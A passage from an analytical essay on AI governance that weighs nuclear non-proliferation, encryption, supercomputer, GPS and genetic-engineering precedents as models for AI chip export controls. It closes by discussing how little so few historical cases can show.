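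Hendrycks and colleagues have a narrower aim than the nuclear comparison suggests. They want to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states, and expect great powers to restrain one another mainly by threatening to sabotage AI projects. The nuclear record does look better against weak opponents. Libya had blueprints and money but failed to build a bomb, and no terrorist group has built one. But weak groups are also the most likely to download a model instead of training one. Hendrycks and colleagues would protect weights separately, through better security at AI companies, but this would not stop such groups from getting weights that a company chooses to publish.

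They also point out that chips have an advantage over uranium, because a manufacturer could design a chip to stop working unless it receives a fresh cryptographic authorisation at regular intervals. They do not expect such measures to be perfectly secure, and none of the older cases shows how well the measures would hold up against a determined government.

### The critics of the nuclear analogy

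AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no equivalent of plutonium, an input that suppliers can keep from others. It cites the smuggling of Nvidia chips and predicts that the lead of today's chip suppliers will be temporary.

Chip smuggling is weak evidence that the chip controls will fail, because Khan's customers smuggled centrifuge parts for years and the nuclear controls survived. A stronger argument is that the suppliers' position depends on skill that competitors can eventually learn. Chinese engineers have already built a prototype of the machine that is hardest to make. But catching up may take a long time, and until then governments can keep most of the best chips from a buyer.

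*Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on military uses of AI, argues that AI has no distinctive hardware or software that a government could restrict without hampering ordinary computing. This may be true of small military systems, but it is hard to reconcile with the American chip rules, which restrict data-centre chips but not office computers.

AI Frontiers also argues that a country's first nuclear weapon transforms its position, while the value of AI grows by degrees. This is plausible for anything short of superintelligence, but it supports chip controls as much as it undermines them. Nuclear controls have failed against a country once it gets one bomb, whereas chip controls that leave a rival with a fifth of the chips it wanted still limit how many models it can train and how many copies it can run. The article's best reply is that open models that quickly catch up with the leading ones may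 soon be good enough for most commercial and military work, so governments would have much less need for a large stock of chips.

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept that AI and nuclear technology both need finite physical inputs. They think the important similarities end there, because nuclear programmes, unlike AI, have a clear line between civilian and military work. For example, an AI system that helps chemists find drugs might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

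Peaceful and military nuclear work are not sharply divided. Several countries have separated plutonium to make reactor fuel, and a centrifuge plant built to fuel power stations could start switching to bomb material within days. But an export official who licenses a centrifuge plant can at least ask inspectors to check the enrichment level afterwards. No comparable measurement would show that a data centre full of AI chips is doing only harmless work.

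Klyman and Piliero would put more effort into limiting what governments do with AI, because nobody can recall a published model. Their precedents include the 2015 promise by the American and Chinese presidents not to steal intellectual property by hacking, and a Cold War agreement that kept American and Soviet ships from manoeuvring dangerously close to each other. Such agreements could outlast a control on hardware because they do not depend on how much hardware a country needs. But they bind only the governments that sign them, and would do little about a criminal group with a downloaded model.

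### Whether AI is like encryption

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, listed four similarities between AI and cryptography: both run on general-purpose hardware, consist of algorithms, have a very wide range of legitimate uses, and can protect people as well as harm them. They thought governments might by default adopt controls on AI similar to those on cryptography, and advised them to avoid this or at least to be very cautious. The same appendix suggests monitoring computing hardware and cites the monitoring of fissile material as a precedent. The two suggestions are consistent because algorithms, unlike computing hardware, resemble encryption software in the table.

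The hardware has become less similar since then. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues could still reasonably ask whether a survey of the world's computing power should include video game consoles, which made up a large share of it. Developers now train the largest models on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Brundage and colleagues had noticed the start of this change and thought that specialised hardware would be easier to secure than ordinary computers.

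The usual lesson from the 1990s is that export controls struggle against software that people can copy at almost no cost. Woodward and Rogoyski accept this lesson and say that open-weight models raise the same problem. They are right about published weights, but copying alone did not end the encryption controls.

A government can still cut customers off from weights that a company keeps on its own servers, as the June 2026 order did. The encryption case has no close parallel to this power, which Woodward and Rogoyski compare to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe and China built their own systems and Russia revived an old one, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

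Their example suggests that controls also differ in how strongly they encourage other countries to build a substitute, which the table leaves out. India built its Param computer partly because of the conditions attached to an American Cray, and the American rules have brought Chinese chipmakers new customers. GPS is the more striking case because some of the countries that paid for an alternative were American allies. A government that uses its control often may therefore lose it sooner, even if the technology doesn't change.

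### When the right comparison changes

Vermeer argues that the right analogy depends on AI's risks and what it takes to develop. If AI is very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical assets that governments can monitor, parts of the nuclear system may suit it. If it poses little risk, the mostly private governance of the Internet may be enough. If it is dangerous but cheap to develop, Vermeer warns against repeating the encryption controls and prefers the approach taken to genetic engineering, where scientists and public bodies worked out research rules together.

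This is the most useful of the published answers, because it sets out what one would have to find out about AI before choosing a precedent. But it presents the possibilities as alternative futures, when a single capability can pass through two of them as the compute it needs falls. A dangerous capability that takes 100,000 chips to develop today fits the nuclear description. Some years later it may take a few dozen chips and fit the description of AI that is dangerous but cheap. By then, newer capabilities may need even larger data centres than today's, so both descriptions would apply to AI at once. A government therefore has to decide which capability it is worried about before it can choose a precedent.

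Controls on genetic engineering have a mixed record too. In the 1970s researchers around the world observed a voluntary pause on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed in 1975 on how to resume them safely. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies. He had broken his own country's rules, and other researchers who knew about the work had not stopped him. Vermeer attributes the earlier success partly to a small research community that kept to narrow technical questions. The AI research community is much larger and has much broader disagreements. When an open letter proposed a pause on some AI research in 2023, even many of its signers ignored it.

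### How much so few cases can show

Six yes-or-no properties can combine in 64 ways, but the table has five columns, two of which describe controls that are only a few years old. No statistical method could separate the effects of the properties with so little data.

Encryption and supercomputers are also not fully independent cases. The same American administration loosened both controls soon after the Cold War ended, under pressure from the same industry. The loss of a main adversary might explain both decisions without any of the properties in the table. Evidence against this explanation is that governments tightened nuclear controls in the same years, with a new list of dual-use goods in 1992 and the Additional Protocol in 1997. But they may have tried harder to control nuclear technology because a nuclear bomb is far more dangerous than a coded message.

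Even a single case usually has several plausible causes. Vermeer attributes the end of the encryption controls largely to a lost consensus between government and industry, Woodward and Rogoyski emphasise the spread of knowledge and free software, and commercial demand fits the dates best. All of these were present at once in the 1990s, so we cannot observe what would have happened if one had been absent. Hatz finds similar concerns among researchers who use the nuclear analogy, including the lack of counterfactuals, the reliance on a single case and possible bias in the historical record.

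Hatz replies that the analogy can be valuable even if it is not close. It provides concepts such as deterrence, helps people avoid repeating plans that have failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These benefits are real, but none helps a government estimate how long a control will last.

The choice of cases is another problem. Vermeer says the RAND report covers its four technologies mainly because influential people already want to copy how governments handled them. Famous cases tend to be dramatic, and historians may never study a control that worked quietly for thirty years. The ingredients of chemical weapons would be a particularly useful addition. They are physical goods that nobody can copy like a file, and ordinary industry uses many of them in large amounts. Roughly the same is true of AI chips. Hendrycks and colleagues mention export controls on those ingredients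 as a precedent but do not examine how well the controls have worked.

"Lasted" and "collapsed" are also simplifications. Pakistan and North Korea got around the nuclear controls, and inspectors have lost track of Iran's most highly enriched uranium. The encryption controls kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for years before they collapsed. Vermeer judges that they probably limited the global spread of strong encryption, while the motivated users who may have worried the government most could still get it. Whether the encryption controls failed therefore depends on which users they were meant to stop.

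The supercomputer controls don't fit clearly into either group. The United States never abolished its limit, but raised it until it covered few of the machines that people wanted to buy. Vermeer defines a governance failure as a bad outcome that results from a breach of the controls. By that definition, the supercomputer rules failed when Arzamas-16 got its American computers, but not when the government raised the limit 974-fold, although the increases weakened the controls far more. Checking only whether a rule is still in force would miss this kind of weakening.

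The case for some of the properties, however, would be just as strong with only one historical example. A government cannot recall a file after thousands of people have copied it, and physicists can calculate why a bomb needs a minimum amount of plutonium. The claims about civilian demand and political agreement depend much more on the historical record, because they concern what governments choose to do under pressure. Two cases from the 1990s are not enough to rule out that a future government would accept a large loss of sales to keep a chip limit in place.
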